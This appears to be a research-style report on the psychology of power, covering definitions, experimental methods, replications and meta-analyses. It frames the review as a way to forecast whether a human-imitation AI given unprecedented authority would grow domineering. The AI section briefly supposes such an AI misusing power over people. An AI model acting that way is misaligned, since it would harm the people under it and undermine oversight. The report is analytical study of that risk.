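# How Gaining Power Changes Human Behavior, and What That Predicts for a Human Imitation Given Unprecedented Authority

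## What psychologists mean by power and how they study it

The psychology of power is the study of how control over other people changes the person who holds it. David Kipnis, an American psychologist, ran one of its early experiments in 1972. The field grew quickly after 2003, when Dacher Keltner, Deborah Gruenfeld and Cameron Anderson proposed approach-inhibition theory, which holds that power makes people focus on rewards and act freely, while lack of power makes them focus on threats and act cautiously. Hundreds of studies have since linked power to bolder action, poorer attention to others, self-serving choices and greater confidence. Some of the best-known results did not hold up when other researchers repeated the experiments with larger samples, so judging a finding requires knowing how the study was done.

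### Power and its neighbors

Most definitions describe power as control over what happens to someone else. Magee and Galinsky (2008), in *Social Hierarchy*, define it as "asymmetric control over valued resources in social relations". Resources include things people want, such as pay or a good reference, and things they want to avoid, such as dismissal or unpleasant work. Because the resource has to be valued, power depends on what the other person wants. A manager who picks the team for a prestigious project has power only over the employees who want to join it. The control is asymmetric when one party depends more on the other, and this dependence shrinks when the weaker party can get the same thing elsewhere. Rock (2013), in *New Insights into Corruption*, a dissertation on power and morality, calls this "outcome control" and describes it as the simplest and most frequently used definition.

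An older tradition equates power with influence. Guinote (2017), in *How Power Affects People*, still defines it as the ability to control or influence another's thoughts, feelings or behavior. Magee and Galinsky object that defining power as successful influence builds the result into the cause, so nobody can ask when powerful people fail to get their way. Under their definition, a person can hold power and never use it. This report therefore uses "power" to mean asymmetric control over resources, rewards or punishments that matter to other people, whether or not the holder feels powerful.

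Several other things tend to accompany power. Status is the respect and esteem of others. Formal authority is an office holder's right to direct people. Guinote defines dominance as behavior aimed at gaining power over others, often through assertive and confident acts. Psychologists also measure dominance as a lasting trait. Social class is a person's standing in society based on wealth, education and occupation.

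A person can have status, formal authority, dominance, high social class or power without having the others. At one firm, a retired engineer of modest means whom everyone still admires has status, though she decides nothing. The fire warden has formal authority, which is a written right to give orders during a drill, but no means of rewarding or punishing anyone. A pushy trainee who talks over his colleagues and gets nowhere shows dominance. A shy, unnoticed intern from a rich family has high social class. A quiet, disliked, badly paid technician who alone can restart the payment system has power, because everyone else's wages depend on him.

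Keltner, Gruenfeld and Anderson drew most of these distinctions in their 2003 paper, according to Psych Safety's summary, *Power, Approach, and Inhibition*. In practice, status can lead to power, as when respected employees are given budgets to run, and people who control budgets may gain respect for it. A study that compares bosses with their staff therefore compares people who differ in power, status and authority at once. Magee and Galinsky expect that observers will tend to see someone who has power but no status as undeserving, and judge that person harshly.

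Social class causes the most confusion. Guinote treats it as only a possible source of power, because it affects a person's access to resources and influential positions. Yet *On power and its corrupting effects* (Tobore, 2023) lists among the effects of power a finding that drivers of expensive cars yield less often to pedestrians. The price of a car is some indication of its owner's wealth, but it does not show whether anyone's job or pay depends on the owner, so findings of this kind are not direct evidence about power.

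Bettache, Travaglino and Beattie (2025), in *Redefining power in social psychology*, agree that resource control is the dominant definition of power but find it too narrow, because it leaves out the ability to decide which issues are discussed at all and the ability to shape what people regard as natural or fair. They add that power and status are nearly identical in some societies and unrelated in others, and that most of the evidence comes from brief laboratory exercises with Western students. The narrow definition is good enough for a participant who plays a manager in an experiment and has a small bonus to divide. But the head of a large institution controls agendas as well as rewards, and few experiments give participants anything close to that control.

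### How researchers produce or find power

The surest way to learn whether power causes a change is to assign it at random. If a coin toss decides who becomes the boss, the two groups should differ at the start only by luck, and a later difference too large for luck to explain must come from something in the treatment. Researchers who only observe existing bosses can't rule out that ambitious or domineering people are more likely to become bosses.

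Role assignment follows this logic most literally. In an experiment in *From Power to Action* (Galinsky, Gruenfeld and Magee, 2003), participants arrived in twos and threes and filled in a leadership questionnaire. The experimenter pretended to score it and then named one of them manager, though the researchers had assigned the roles at random beforehand. Managers learned that they would direct the others in building a Lego model, evaluate them in private, and split a $15 bonus among everyone, themselves included. The builders could not evaluate the manager. Everyone then did a supposedly unrelated computer task, which was the real measurement.

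This gives people actual control over others, at least as far as they know, but it can also affect their behavior in other ways. Galinsky and colleagues point out that managers may act boldly because they think the role calls for it, or choose hastily because they are busy planning. In their own procedure, the experimenter also told managers that their answers showed they were best suited to the job, and such praise may change behavior on its own.

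To get around the first two problems, the same team used a recall task. Some participants wrote about an incident in which they had power over someone, meaning that they controlled whether that person got something he or she wanted, or were in a position to evaluate the person. Others wrote about an incident in which someone had such power over them. The task is cheap, takes minutes, and gives neither group a role to live up to. But it doesn't change how much power anyone has, and critics doubt that remembering power is much like having it. Some researchers use an even less direct method, in which participants unscramble sentences containing words such as "authority" and "commands".

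Randomly assigning people to high or low power doesn't show which condition changed their behavior unless there is also a neutral group. If the powerful group takes more risks than the powerless group, power may have made the first group bolder, or powerlessness may have made the second more timid. In *Low power individuals in social power research*, Schaerer, du Plessis and colleagues (2018) reviewed 399 studies and found that 257 of them (64.4%) compared high power only with low power. Just 68 included high, low and neutral conditions. Yet when Schaerer and colleagues looked at how researchers explained results from two-group designs, more than half credited high power. This matters for prediction because, if powerlessness causes most of the difference, promoting someone who was never powerless may change their behavior rather little.

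Surveys that measure power by workplace rank are more realistic than experiments but less controlled. *Cheating at the Top* (2021), which examines dishonesty, asked working people to place themselves on a seven-level organization chart and to say whether they supervised anyone. The researchers counted people as power holders if they supervised someone and placed themselves in the top five levels. They treated dominance as a separate trait so as not to confuse it with power. But supervisors are also likely to be older, better paid and more respected than the people they supervise, and the effects of these differences could be mistaken for effects of power. A survey taken on one day also cannot show whether the conduct or the promotion came first.

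Company and public records capture real decisions that were not made for a study. For example, Galinsky and colleagues cite work on United States Supreme Court opinions which found that justices on unanimous courts weighed fewer of the pros and cons than justices in majorities that faced vocal dissent. This fits the idea that power reduces deliberation, but it fits equally well with the idea that easy cases produce both unanimous courts and simple opinions. Records of executives' pay and acquisitions raise a similar problem, because firms do not choose their chief executives at random.

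A few researchers have used random assignment in the workplace. An article on the LSE blog describes an experiment with 108 managers and leaders over ten workdays. They did an exercise meant to make them feel powerful on half the days and a neutral one on the other half, so each person served as their own comparison. Personality and rank stayed the same from day to day, but so did the participants' real power, so the experiment could test only the effects of feeling powerful.

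### Reading the numbers

Researchers report the difference between two groups as an effect size, d, which is the gap between the group averages divided by the standard deviation, the typical spread of individuals around their average. If scores follow a bell curve, a person picked at random from the higher-scoring group will outscore one picked at random from the lower-scoring group about 56% of the time when d is 0.2 and about 71% when d is 0.8, compared with 50% if the groups were the same. A correlation, r, measures how closely two variables move together, from -1 to 1, with 0 meaning no straight-line relation. For two groups of equal size, an r of 0.1 corresponds to a d of roughly 0.2. Neither d nor r shows whether one thing caused another, which can be judged only from the study's design.

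A direct replication repeats a study with the same procedure, usually with more people, to see whether it produces the same result. In preregistration, researchers publicly commit to their hypotheses and analysis before they collect data, to keep them from trying many analyses and reporting only the one that worked. Schaerer and colleagues, for example, followed their review with two experiments, one of which was a preregistered replication with participants from a different pool.

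A meta-analysis pools the results of many studies to estimate an average effect and to see when it is larger or smaller. One led by Tyler Sabey of Arizona State University combined 1,712 effect sizes from 432 manuscripts, with 269,534 participants in all, according to the W. P. Carey School of Business article *Why power makes people bolder* (2026). Pooling this much data reduces the role of chance, but it doesn't correct flaws that many of the studies share. The average will also be too high if researchers tend to publish studies that find an effect and leave the others unpublished.

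### Kipnis's experiment and an attempt to repeat it

In Kipnis's 1972 study, *Does Power Corrupt?*, 28 business students each supervised workers from a distance in a simulated job. Half had powers that included raising or cutting workers' pay, transferring them and firing them, while the other half had to rely on persuasion. Kipnis then looked at how the students tried to influence the workers and what they thought of the workers afterwards.

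*Replication of Kipnis' "Does Power Corrupt?"* (MacLellan, 2013) reports that the students with powers made 198 attempts to influence their workers, about 14 each, and that only 32 of these (16%) relied on persuasion. The students without powers used persuasion in 100% of their attempts, but they had no other option, so the contrast is less informative than it looks. The result does show that people given such powers will readily use them, even when they could still try persuasion.

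Students with powers rated their workers' ability and value to the company lower than students without powers did, and were less inclined to rehire them or recommend them for promotion. They tended to attribute the workers' effort to outside causes such as pay, while students without powers were almost three times as likely to credit the workers' own motivation. Of the students with powers, 35% said they would like to meet a worker over a coffee or a Coke, compared with 79% of those without. Self-esteem did not differ between the groups.

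One plausible explanation for these results is that a boss who gets compliance by paying or threatening a worker comes to believe that the payment or threat caused the compliance, thinks less of the worker, and keeps a distance. Random assignment supports the claim that having powers lowered students' opinions of workers, but not the rest of this explanation. Within the group that had powers, students who tried to influence a worker more often also rated the worker's worth lower, but they may have stepped in more often because they already thought poorly of the worker. The groups were also small, with 14 students in each, so 35% and 79% are about five and eleven people. If three of the students had answered differently, the gap could have halved.

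More than forty years after the original study, MacLellan, writing a bachelor's honors thesis at Saint Mary's University in Halifax, searched the literature and asked a group of experts in the field for a published replication, and found none. He attempted one himself as a pilot with seven students, four in business and three in international development. Each student supervised two fictitious workers, who were supposedly solving Sudoku puzzles in another room, and motivated them by email. Four of the seven students could offer a two-dollar raise, threaten a two-dollar deduction, or fire a worker.

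MacLellan counted two uses of power in 28 attempts, one among the 16 made by students with powers and one among the 12 made by students without. He saw no clear difference in how the two groups rated their workers, and suggested that managers had come to find the blatant use of power less acceptable. The data cannot support that explanation. He counted only threats of punishment, although every student with powers offered a raise, so his count is not comparable with the 84% of attempts in which Kipnis's students used their powers. Three of the seven participants also openly questioned whether the workers existed. The pilot is close to uninformative as a test of Kipnis's original result, which remains suggestive but unconfirmed, much as it was in 1972.

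### From people to human imitations

A human imitation is an AI system built to act as a particular human, or humans in general, would act in its situation. The LessWrong forum post *notes on the psychology of power* uses findings about powerful people as clues to how an AI might treat humans once it had power over them. This analogy is loose for AI systems in general but closer for a human imitation, because its builders set out to copy human behavior, including whatever power does to people. If an institution gave a faithful imitation of an ordinary, decent person authority over more people than any individual has ever held, the imitation might keep acting as that person acts today, or it might change as people do when they gain power. Predicting which would happen depends on how power changes people, and on whether evidence from students dividing small bonuses, from managers and from officeholders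 can support a forecast about authority on that scale.

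## Felt power and structural power

Structural power is the power a person actually has through a position, a contract or control of resources, whether or not the person feels it. Felt power is a person's own sense of being able to influence others. A supervisor who decides twenty people's pay has structural power even if she sincerely says "I have no power here," which is accurate only about her felt power. Similarly, a technician who alone can restart his firm's payment system has power over everyone there, though he may never have thought of it that way. If he starts ordering people about only once he realizes how much they need him, a feeling of power is behind the change. If he changes without that realization, say because colleagues have begun to flatter him, his position is enough to change him.

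### How researchers measure each

The usual measure of felt power is the Sense of Power scale, which Cameron Anderson, Oliver John and Dacher Keltner published in 2012. *It's All About Power* (Körner, Heydasch and Schütz, 2022) reprints its eight statements next to a German version. Respondents rate each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Four statements express power, such as "I think I have a great deal of power" and "If I want to, I get to make the decisions." The other four express a lack of it, such as "My wishes do not carry much weight" and "My ideas and opinions are often ignored", so researchers reverse their scores before combining all eight. The opening words specify the relationship, which can be a particular friendship or "my relationships with others". Anderson and his colleagues found only moderate agreement between the same person's scores in different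 relationships, so somebody can feel powerful as a parent and powerless at work.

No statement is about pay, budgets or dismissal, and several are about being heard. In a sample of 573 adults, Körner and colleagues found an average score of 5.55 for being able to get people to listen, but 3.57, below the midpoint, for having a great deal of power. A high score therefore shows that people think others take them seriously, but not necessarily that they think they command anything.

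Structural power has no standard scale. *When, why, and how do powerholders "feel the power"?* (Tost, 2015) lists four common indicators: formal rank, number of direct reports, membership in influential committees, and a social network position that gives control over information. The size of a person's budget or the right to set pay comes closer to the definition, because it identifies the resource that others want. These indicators can conflict. For example, a chief executive's assistant has low rank but may decide who gets a meeting. Even a count of subordinates is ambiguous, because each one depends on the boss but also makes demands on the boss's time.

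### How closely the two agree

In the same German sample, felt power correlated only 0.20 with having managerial responsibility and 0.18 with socioeconomic status. Its correlation with the number of employees a person supervised was -0.03, or 0.08 after excluding one outlier who supervised 600. The correlations with personality were much stronger: 0.60 with dominance, 0.52 with self-esteem and -0.54 with neuroticism, the tendency toward anxiety and low mood. Judging by these numbers, felt power is more closely related to people's temperament than to their jobs. But the respondents were students at a distance-learning university, and few of them are likely to have run anything large. A sample with little variation in structural power usually produces a weaker correlation than one that ranges from cleaners to chief executives.

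Wei and Jiao (2025), in *The behavioral theory of approach-inhibition of power*, pooled nine samples with 2,404 people and found a stronger correlation between structural and felt power: 0.39, or 0.42 after correcting for measurement error. If both kinds of power follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.39 means that about 63 of every 100 people with above-average structural power also have above-average felt power. At 0.20 the number would be 56, and with no correlation it would be 50. Knowing someone's position therefore helps modestly in guessing how powerful that person feels.

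People's misjudgments of their own power explain only part of the gap between felt and structural power. The Sense of Power scale concerns influence, and a persuasive or well-liked person can influence others without controlling anything those others need. The correlation between felt and structural power would therefore be below 1 even if everyone judged their own situation perfectly.

### When position and feeling come apart

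An executive who can fire two thousand people may still feel besieged. Tost suggests this may happen because the executive suspects that staff see the appointment as undeserved, depends on people who can refuse to cooperate, or doubts his or her own ability to do the job. In one of Tost's examples, a dean has the formal right to impose a major initiative but needs the professors to carry it out. She may report having little power because she expects a backlash if she uses her authority.

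The dean's feeling is partly accurate, since the professors control something she needs. An executive whose board is about to vote on her dismissal has a lot of power over her staff and very little over the board, but her rank reflects only her power over the staff. The feeling can also affect behavior. According to Tost, Joris Lammers and colleagues showed in 2008 that when people regard power as illegitimate, its usual effect reverses and the powerless become readier to act than the powerful.

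A permit clerk who enjoys sending back applications over a missing signature is in nearly the opposite position. The clerk ranks near the bottom and manages nobody, but controls a permit that an applicant needs to open a shop. Being able to refuse the permit is structural power, though narrow, and enjoying it is a sign of felt power. If the clerk becomes petty, a survey that measures power by rank will record the pettiness as the behavior of a powerless employee. A junior colleague who feels just as important but cannot grant or refuse anything has only felt power.

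Neither measure captures what happens when a person holds power but gets little respect. Nathanael Fast, Nir Halevy and Adam Galinsky tested this combination in *The destructive nature of power without status* (2012). They randomly assigned participants to roles that differed in prestige and in control over a partner, then let them choose tasks for the partner to perform. Participants with control but a low-prestige role chose more demeaning tasks than the others did. The researchers attribute this to resentment at being looked down on, which power lets people act on. On the Sense of Power scale, a despised boss could agree both that she makes the decisions and that others ignore her opinions, and so get the same middling score as someone with moderate power and moderate respect.

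### Comparing their links to behavior

The largest comparison of the two kinds of power is Wei and Jiao's meta-analysis, which covers 154 Chinese and English publications from 2003 to 2023, with 245 samples and 261 effect sizes. They sorted 61 behaviors into two groups. Approach behavior helps a person obtain rewards and opportunities, and includes speaking up, innovating, taking risks, lying and aggression. Inhibited behavior is a response to threat and punishment, such as silence, withdrawal and compliance. Following approach-inhibition theory, they also classed helping, donating, trusting and leaders' self-sacrifice as inhibited. Their average correlations, corrected for measurement error, were as follows.

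| | Approach behavior | Inhibited behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Structural power | 0.093 (39 effect sizes) | 0.088 (5 effect sizes) |
| Felt power | 0.233 (154 effect sizes) | -0.160 (63 effect sizes) |

People who feel powerful act more boldly and hold back less, as the theory predicts. People with structural power also act a little more boldly, but they hold back slightly more, which the theory does not predict.

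Wei and Jiao fitted a path model to find out why. It splits the link between structural power and behavior into an indirect part, which runs through felt power, and a direct part. For approach behavior, the indirect part was 0.088 and the direct part was indistinguishable from zero, with a 95% confidence interval from -0.023 to 0.035. (Wei and Jiao print the direct coefficient as 0.06, which lies outside that interval. The correct value is almost certainly 0.006, since 0.088 and 0.006 add up to the model's total correlation of 0.094.) For inhibited behavior, the indirect part was -0.089 and the direct part was 0.166. Taken at face value, these figures mean that a promotion makes people bolder only to the extent that they feel more powerful, while something else about the position makes them hold back or help more.

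Felt power was also the better predictor. It accounted for 89% of the variation the two kinds of power jointly explained in approach behavior, and 66% in inhibited behavior. But Wei and Jiao's correlations imply that the two together explain only about 4% of the variation in either type of behavior. The results also varied widely between studies. Wei and Jiao estimate that 80% of the true correlations between felt power and approach behavior lie between -0.15 and 0.55, so in some settings people who feel powerful may be no bolder than others. Culture explains part of this spread, as the link was stronger in countries where people more readily accept unequal power. The slope implies a correlation about 0.16 higher in China than in the United States.

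*Leaders' sense of power and team performance* separately suggests that felt power matters beyond position. In that study of 70 work teams, leaders who felt more powerful had less conflict with their members and better-performing teams, even after the researchers accounted for hierarchical status. This held only where members saw their tasks as highly interdependent.

The coding in the meta-analysis weakens its comparison of felt and structural power. Wei and Jiao reasonably counted recall tasks as felt power, but they also counted role assignment, which can give participants real control, and measures of a person's power to reward or coerce. Some of the evidence about felt power is therefore also evidence about structural power. The remaining evidence about structural power comes from job levels and company data, so the model's "direct effect" may only reflect firms promoting people who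 are already helpful or careful.

The surprising result for inhibited behavior is the least secure, because it depends on five effect sizes from 2,708 people, a weakness that Wei and Jiao acknowledge. They suggest that some people don't notice the power they have and so keep behaving like the powerless. The model cannot show this, because a chief executive who knows how powerful she is may still keep quiet if a careless remark would move the share price. Since the inhibited group includes both silence and generosity, we also can't tell from the coefficient of 0.166 whether people in powerful positions are more timid or kinder. The two studies they cite as illustrations are about helping and prosocial behavior, which suggests kindness.

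### Power as responsibility

Tost had proposed a reason for such kindness ten years earlier. Tost argues that powerful people who think about how much others depend on them come to feel responsible, meaning obliged to act for the others' benefit, and that people in real positions of power are constantly reminded of this dependence. For example, an employee asks for time off to look after a sick relative, or a manager meets employees' families at an office party and realizes that they live on wages she controls. Someone who feels powerful without holding such a position doesn't get these reminders. Tost expects the sense of responsibility to be stronger among women and among people who generally pay more attention to others.

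Michel Handgraaf and colleagues provided some of the evidence in 2008 with bargaining games. In an ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other can reject the offer, which costs both of them money. According to Tost, proposers became more selfish as the recipients' power shrank, but more generous when the recipients had no power at all. Proposers apparently felt responsible for recipients who depended on them completely.

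Tost also compared the methods used in the studies the article cites. The recall task was used in 11 of the 13 studies in which power reduced attention or generosity to others, while 9 of the 13 in which power increased them used role assignment. This pattern would be expected if people feel more responsible for those who really depend on them, because participants in a recall task typically write about power over one person and then make decisions that affect someone else. Kipnis's 1972 experiment is an exception, because students given real powers thought worse of their workers. But Tost points out that participants were told supervisors and workers would sit in separate rooms because personality clashes had disrupted earlier sessions. That may have led them to expect conflict.

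The count is only suggestive. Tost calls it exploratory, and it covers only papers that the article already cited. All 11 recall studies come from three papers, and Galinsky is an author of each, so the pattern could reflect one group's choice of questions and measures as much as the recall task. However, Annika Scholl and colleagues describe the same contradiction. They note that power predicted less compassion in some research and more sensitivity to others' feelings elsewhere, and they warn against assuming that it has one effect in all conditions.

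Wei and Jiao's findings fit Tost's argument only in part. Tost predicts that structural power makes people more responsive to others, and the small positive correlation between structural power and inhibited behavior is compatible with that. But Tost attributes this responsiveness to felt power, arguing that people who notice they are powerful realize that others depend on them and feel responsible. In the path model, felt power reduced inhibited behavior, while structural power increased it directly. Both accounts could still be right if felt power makes people considerate when they hold a real position of power and inconsiderate when they don't. The path model can't test this because it adds up separate average effects. Testing it would require studies that vary both kinds of power independently.

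### Power over others and freedom from others

The word "power" blurs another distinction besides the one between position and feeling. *Differentiating Social and Personal Power* (Lammers, Stoker and Stapel, 2009) distinguishes social power, which is power over other people, from personal power, which is freedom from other people's influence. The two often coincide, since a promotion usually brings both more subordinates and less supervision. But a middle manager with thirty staff who must clear every decision with her own boss has social power and little personal power. A novelist living off her savings has personal power, but nobody depends on her. This report uses "power" to mean only social power.

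Lammers, Stoker and Stapel reasoned that social power ties people to others while personal power detaches them. They therefore expected the two to have opposite effects on stereotyping, which depends on attention to others, and similar effects on approach tendencies, which do not. In an experiment with 113 participants and a large field study, they reported that social power reduced stereotyping, personal power increased it, and both strengthened approach tendencies. If this is right, independence may explain the common finding that powerful people pay little attention to others, and a leader whom others can still check might not show the same inattention. Stapel admitted in 2011 to fabricating data in a number of publications, so an independent repeat of the experiment was especially desirable.

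Mayiwar and Lai (2019) repeated that study with 295 participants in *Replication of Study 1 in "Differentiating Social and Personal Power"*. Participants with social power again stereotyped less than those with personal power, but neither group differed significantly from the control group, and the effects were considerably smaller than in the original. Neither kind of power increased approach tendencies compared with the control condition.

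Lammers and Stoker disputed this reading in a reply, *Social and Personal Power* (2019). They argued that the new data largely supported them, because the two kinds of power again produced different levels of stereotyping and similar levels of approach. They blamed the smaller stereotyping effects on an unreliable measure and said the data were still compatible with medium-sized effects. They attributed the missing effect on approach to a change in the instructions.

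The point about measurement is fair, since a noisy measure makes real differences look smaller. This makes the replication a weaker test than its sample size suggests, but it is not evidence that the two kinds of power differ. The argument about approach is less convincing, because the two groups would also show similar levels of approach if neither kind of power had any effect, and the comparison with the control group showed no effect. FORRT's *Differentiating Social and Personal Power*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists the outcome as mixed. *The effects of social vs. personal power on universal dimensions* (2023), a later experiment with 377 people, also found that the two kinds of power had different effects, in this case on how warm and how competent participants judged rich or poor people to be. The distinction is worth keeping, but there is no good estimate of how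 much difference it makes.

### What each kind of study can predict

Of the 261 effect sizes in Wei and Jiao's meta-analysis, 217 are for felt power and only 44 for structural power. Researchers can change how powerful people feel more easily than they can change people's positions. When Körner and colleagues gave 175 people a recall task, those who wrote about having power scored higher on felt power than those who wrote about lacking it (d = 0.34). Such participants' later behavior may show how a passing sense of influence affects people, but it cannot show how they would act in a position where subordinates flatter them and other people lose their jobs because of their mistakes.

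In the path model, a person one standard deviation higher in structural power is about 0.42 standard deviations higher in felt power, which in turn goes with about 0.09 standard deviations more approach behavior. By this rough estimate, someone who used the felt-power correlation of 0.23 to forecast the effect of a promotion would expect about two and a half times as much change as the model implies.

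Research on people in real positions of power has the opposite gap, since they may not feel powerful. A finding that managers behave like everyone else in an experiment therefore does not show that feeling powerful is harmless. Likewise, an executive's caution while she feels besieged is poor evidence of how she would act once she felt secure.

A human imitation in charge of an institution would have structural power from the first day, because people would depend on its decisions whether or not it can feel powerful. The closest human evidence therefore comes from people who actually controlled what others received.

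## Whether the standard experiments create power at all

Most experiments on power give nobody control over what other people receive. In a review of 399 experiments, 54% relied on priming, which means bringing the idea of power to mind through a memory, an imagined role or a set of words, in the hope that this will change behavior (Khademi, Schmid Mast and colleagues, 2021, *The problem of demand effects in power studies*). The recall task, which uses a memory, is probably the most common form. It produced the well-known finding that power weakens perspective-taking, but that finding did not replicate in a later, larger study.

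### What the recall task assumes

Imada, Hopthrow and Zibell (2023), in *Does the Sense of Power Influence Reputational Concern?*, used a typical version. Participants first read a cover story that the study was about personality and relationships. The researchers then randomly assigned them to write at least three sentences about having power, about lacking it or, in the control group, about a social interaction from the day before. Participants then answered questions about the outcome, in this case how much they cared about their reputation, and completed the Sense of Power scale.

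If the groups differ on the outcome, researchers usually attribute the difference to power. That conclusion is sound only if recalling the memory changes participants' sense of power, the change lasts until the researchers measure the outcome, and participants don't guess the hypothesis. If either of the first two conditions fails, a null result is not evidence about the effects of power. A positive result may show only how participants think powerful people behave if they guessed the hypothesis.

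### Whether remembering power makes people feel powerful

Imada and colleagues ran three preregistered studies to test whether power makes people care less about their reputation. In the first, 283 students rated how powerful they felt out of 7. The average was 4.50 after they recalled having power, 4.52 after they recalled an ordinary interaction and 4.64 after they recalled being powerless. These differences are small enough to be chance, and they are opposite to the intended effect. In the second study, 288 British adults filled in the missing letters of words about dominance, subordination or neither, and this did not change how powerful they felt either.

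The researchers suspected that students had rushed the recall task, since the median student had spent 139 seconds on it, including the time to read the instructions. The statements on the scale also sound as if they are about a person's life in general. So for the third study they advertised a longer survey, asked detailed questions about the remembered event, and added the word "currently" to each statement. This time people who recalled power averaged 4.77, compared with 4.37 in the control group and 4.21 among those who recalled powerlessness. The gap between the power and control groups, about 0.4 standard deviations, is unlikely to be due to chance, but the gap between the control and powerlessness groups could be. Concern for reputation was still almost identical in the three groups, at 5.10, 5.00 and 4.99.

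Khademi and colleagues found a much larger shift in felt power with the same kind of task. They recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. As soon as participants finished writing, they answered a single question about how powerful they felt. The averages were 5.16 after recalling power, 3.94 after describing a trip to the grocery store and 2.56 after recalling powerlessness. The difference between the first and last groups is a d of 1.63, nearly five times the 0.34 that Körner and colleagues found with the eight-statement scale. A likely reason is that people asked directly about power, seconds after writing about it, base their answer partly on what they wrote. That is harder to do with statements about whether other people listen to you.

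The online workers who supply much of the data may also respond poorly to the recall task. *Effects of Participant Displeasure on the Social-Psychological Study of Power* (Rinderknecht, 2019) reports that Mechanical Turk workers widely dislike it. Khademi and colleagues cite a finding from the same research that 41% of participants said they came across such tasks at least once a week. Doing a familiar task for little pay presumably makes it harder to feel powerful. In Rinderknecht's experiment, recalling power did not produce the expected positive emotion, and it raised workers' sense of power less than another priming method that they were more willing to do.

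### Whether the feeling lasts and affects behavior

In 2012 Pascal Burgmer and Birte Englich reported that people who had been thinking about power putted golf balls and threw darts much better than others, with effect sizes of 0.71 and 0.73. Cusack, Vezenkova and colleagues (2015), in *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Burgmer & Englich (2012)*, repeated the golf experiment twice and tested the idea on other tasks, but did not repeat the darts experiment.

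In their first attempt, 73 students wrote for three minutes about having power or about an ordinary interaction. They then took two practice putts and eight that counted, with a piece of candy promised for each success. Those who recalled power made 4.25 putts on average, and the others made 4.05. A different experimenter then tested another 70 students at twice the distance. The averages were 2.31 and 1.71, a difference that could still be due to chance. Two preregistered online experiments replaced golf with tracing a shape as if in a mirror, and in one of them participants searched for words such as "boss" and "authority" instead of recalling a memory. Across all four experiments, with 603 people, the effect was 0.09 (95% confidence interval -0.07 to 0.22). Adding the original golf and darts data raises the estimate to 0.19.

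The participants had followed their instructions, since raters who did not know which group a writer was in saw far more power in the essays about power (d = 3.7). But when the experimenters asked participants after the performance task how much they had felt in charge during the remembered event, the groups differed by only 0.4. Earlier studies that measured this immediately after the writing had found an average difference of 2.5. The comparison is imperfect because Cusack's team used a shorter answer scale by mistake, and the question was more about the memory than the person's present state. Still, it suggests that the memory loses much of its effect within minutes. Researchers who check felt power right after the writing may therefore overestimate how powerful participants feel when their behavior is measured later.

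Other details make it doubtful that feeling powerful caused even the small differences Cusack and colleagues saw. In a fifth experiment, students had three minutes to form words from a set of letters. Those who recalled power made about 25 words and the others about 22, even though the two groups reported having felt almost equally in charge. The gap could be chance, but the researchers suggest that writing about power may be more engaging than writing about an ordinary conversation.

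Wei and Jiao's correlation of 0.23 between felt power and approach behavior can be used to estimate roughly how large an effect to expect. Even if that link is entirely causal, a rise in felt power of 0.4 standard deviations, the largest Imada and colleagues achieved, would change behavior by only about 0.09 standard deviations. An experiment would need roughly 1,900 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this. Null results from a few dozen or a few hundred people therefore don't show that felt power has no effect. But an effect of 0.7 standard deviations from a few minutes of writing is far larger than the resulting rise in felt power could plausibly produce.

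### What participants and experimenters expect

Participants who guess what a study is about may behave as they think they are supposed to, which psychologists call a demand effect. The recall task is prone to this effect because its instructions have to mention power.

Khademi and colleagues measured how often participants guess the hypothesis. Of their 1,633 participants, some did the recall task and others took part in groups of seven, in which an allocator divided five lottery tickets among five receivers while an observer watched. The allocators had real control over something other people wanted, and their instructions never mentioned power. In each method, the researchers asked half the participants how powerful they felt before measuring their willingness to take risks. At the end, participants chose the study's topic from 18 options, with a ten-cent bonus for the right one, and said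 what they thought the hypothesis was. The table shows the share who correctly answered that power increases risk-taking.

| | Not asked how powerful they felt | Asked how powerful they felt |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing lottery tickets | 7% | 32% |
| Recall task | 33% | 46% |

These figures are probably too high, since a list of options and a bonus may have prompted guesses people would not otherwise have made. When the researchers asked what the study was about without giving options, between 0.5% and 12% of participants mentioned power or risk-taking. By either measure, the recall task revealed the study's purpose more often than the lottery tickets did.

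People who guess a study's hypothesis don't necessarily act on it. Power raised people's ratings of their own willingness to take risks by only 0.17 points out of 7, and had no detectable effect on two tasks in which risky choices affected their pay. The effect on self-ratings was not reliably larger where more people had guessed the hypothesis. Khademi and colleagues thus showed that the recall task creates a large opportunity for demand effects, but not that these effects explain the published findings.

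Experimenters can also pass on their expectations to participants. In *The role of experimenter belief in social priming* (Gilder and Heerey, 2018), experimenters entered each participant's condition, high or low power, into a computer. Without their knowledge, the computer assigned the opposite condition half the time. Participants unscrambled sentences designed to make them feel powerful or powerless, then did another task. In four experiments with four different tasks, including one on risk-taking, participants' behavior depended on which condition the experimenter believed they were in, not on which sentences they had unscrambled.

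The experimenters had probably treated people differently without meaning to. The Association for Psychological Science's *Experimenters' Expectations May Shape Priming Results* reports that participants found their experimenter friendlier and more trustworthy when the experimenter thought the participants were in the high-power group. Some participants in earlier studies may therefore have acted more boldly because the experimenter was nicer to them. Readers often can't check this. *Low Hopes, High Expectations*, by Klein, Doyen and colleagues, examined two leading journals and found that descriptions of methods frequently omit whether an experimenter was in the room.

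Gilder and Heerey did not test the recall task, so their results show a risk for studies that use it face to face. Experimenters' beliefs can't account for effects found in studies run entirely online, where participants never meet anyone.

### The reply that the memory must come easily

In *Ease of Retrieval Moderates the Effects of Power* (2017), Lammers, Dubois and colleagues defend the recall task by arguing that it works when the memory comes easily. They start from a 1991 experiment by Norbert Schwarz and colleagues, in which people who had to list twelve times they had been assertive rated themselves as less assertive than people who had to list six did. The struggle to find twelve apparently persuaded them that they were not very assertive. Similarly, someone who has to search for a memory of having power may conclude that he rarely has any, and the memory won't make him feel powerful.

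In three of their four experiments, participants recalled having or lacking power, answered the outcome questions, and then rated how easily the memory had come. In the first, with 97 people, recalling power instead of powerlessness raised confidence by 1.17 points out of 7 among people who found recall easy (one standard deviation above average), but did not raise it among those who found it hard. The other two measured how quickly participants would move out at a landlord's request and how acceptable they found speeding when late for an appointment. Neither showed a significant overall effect of power. Among people who found recall easy, those who had recalled power said they would take longer to move out and were more tolerant of speeding. Among those who found it hard, the difference tended to reverse.

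However, people who easily remember being in charge may often be in charge, and may differ from others in many ways. The fourth experiment deals with this by randomly assigning its 202 participants to describe either two episodes or eight, which is harder. After two episodes, recalling power produced much more confidence than recalling powerlessness (5.26 against 4.09, d = 1.03). After eight, confidence hardly differed (4.76 against 4.62).

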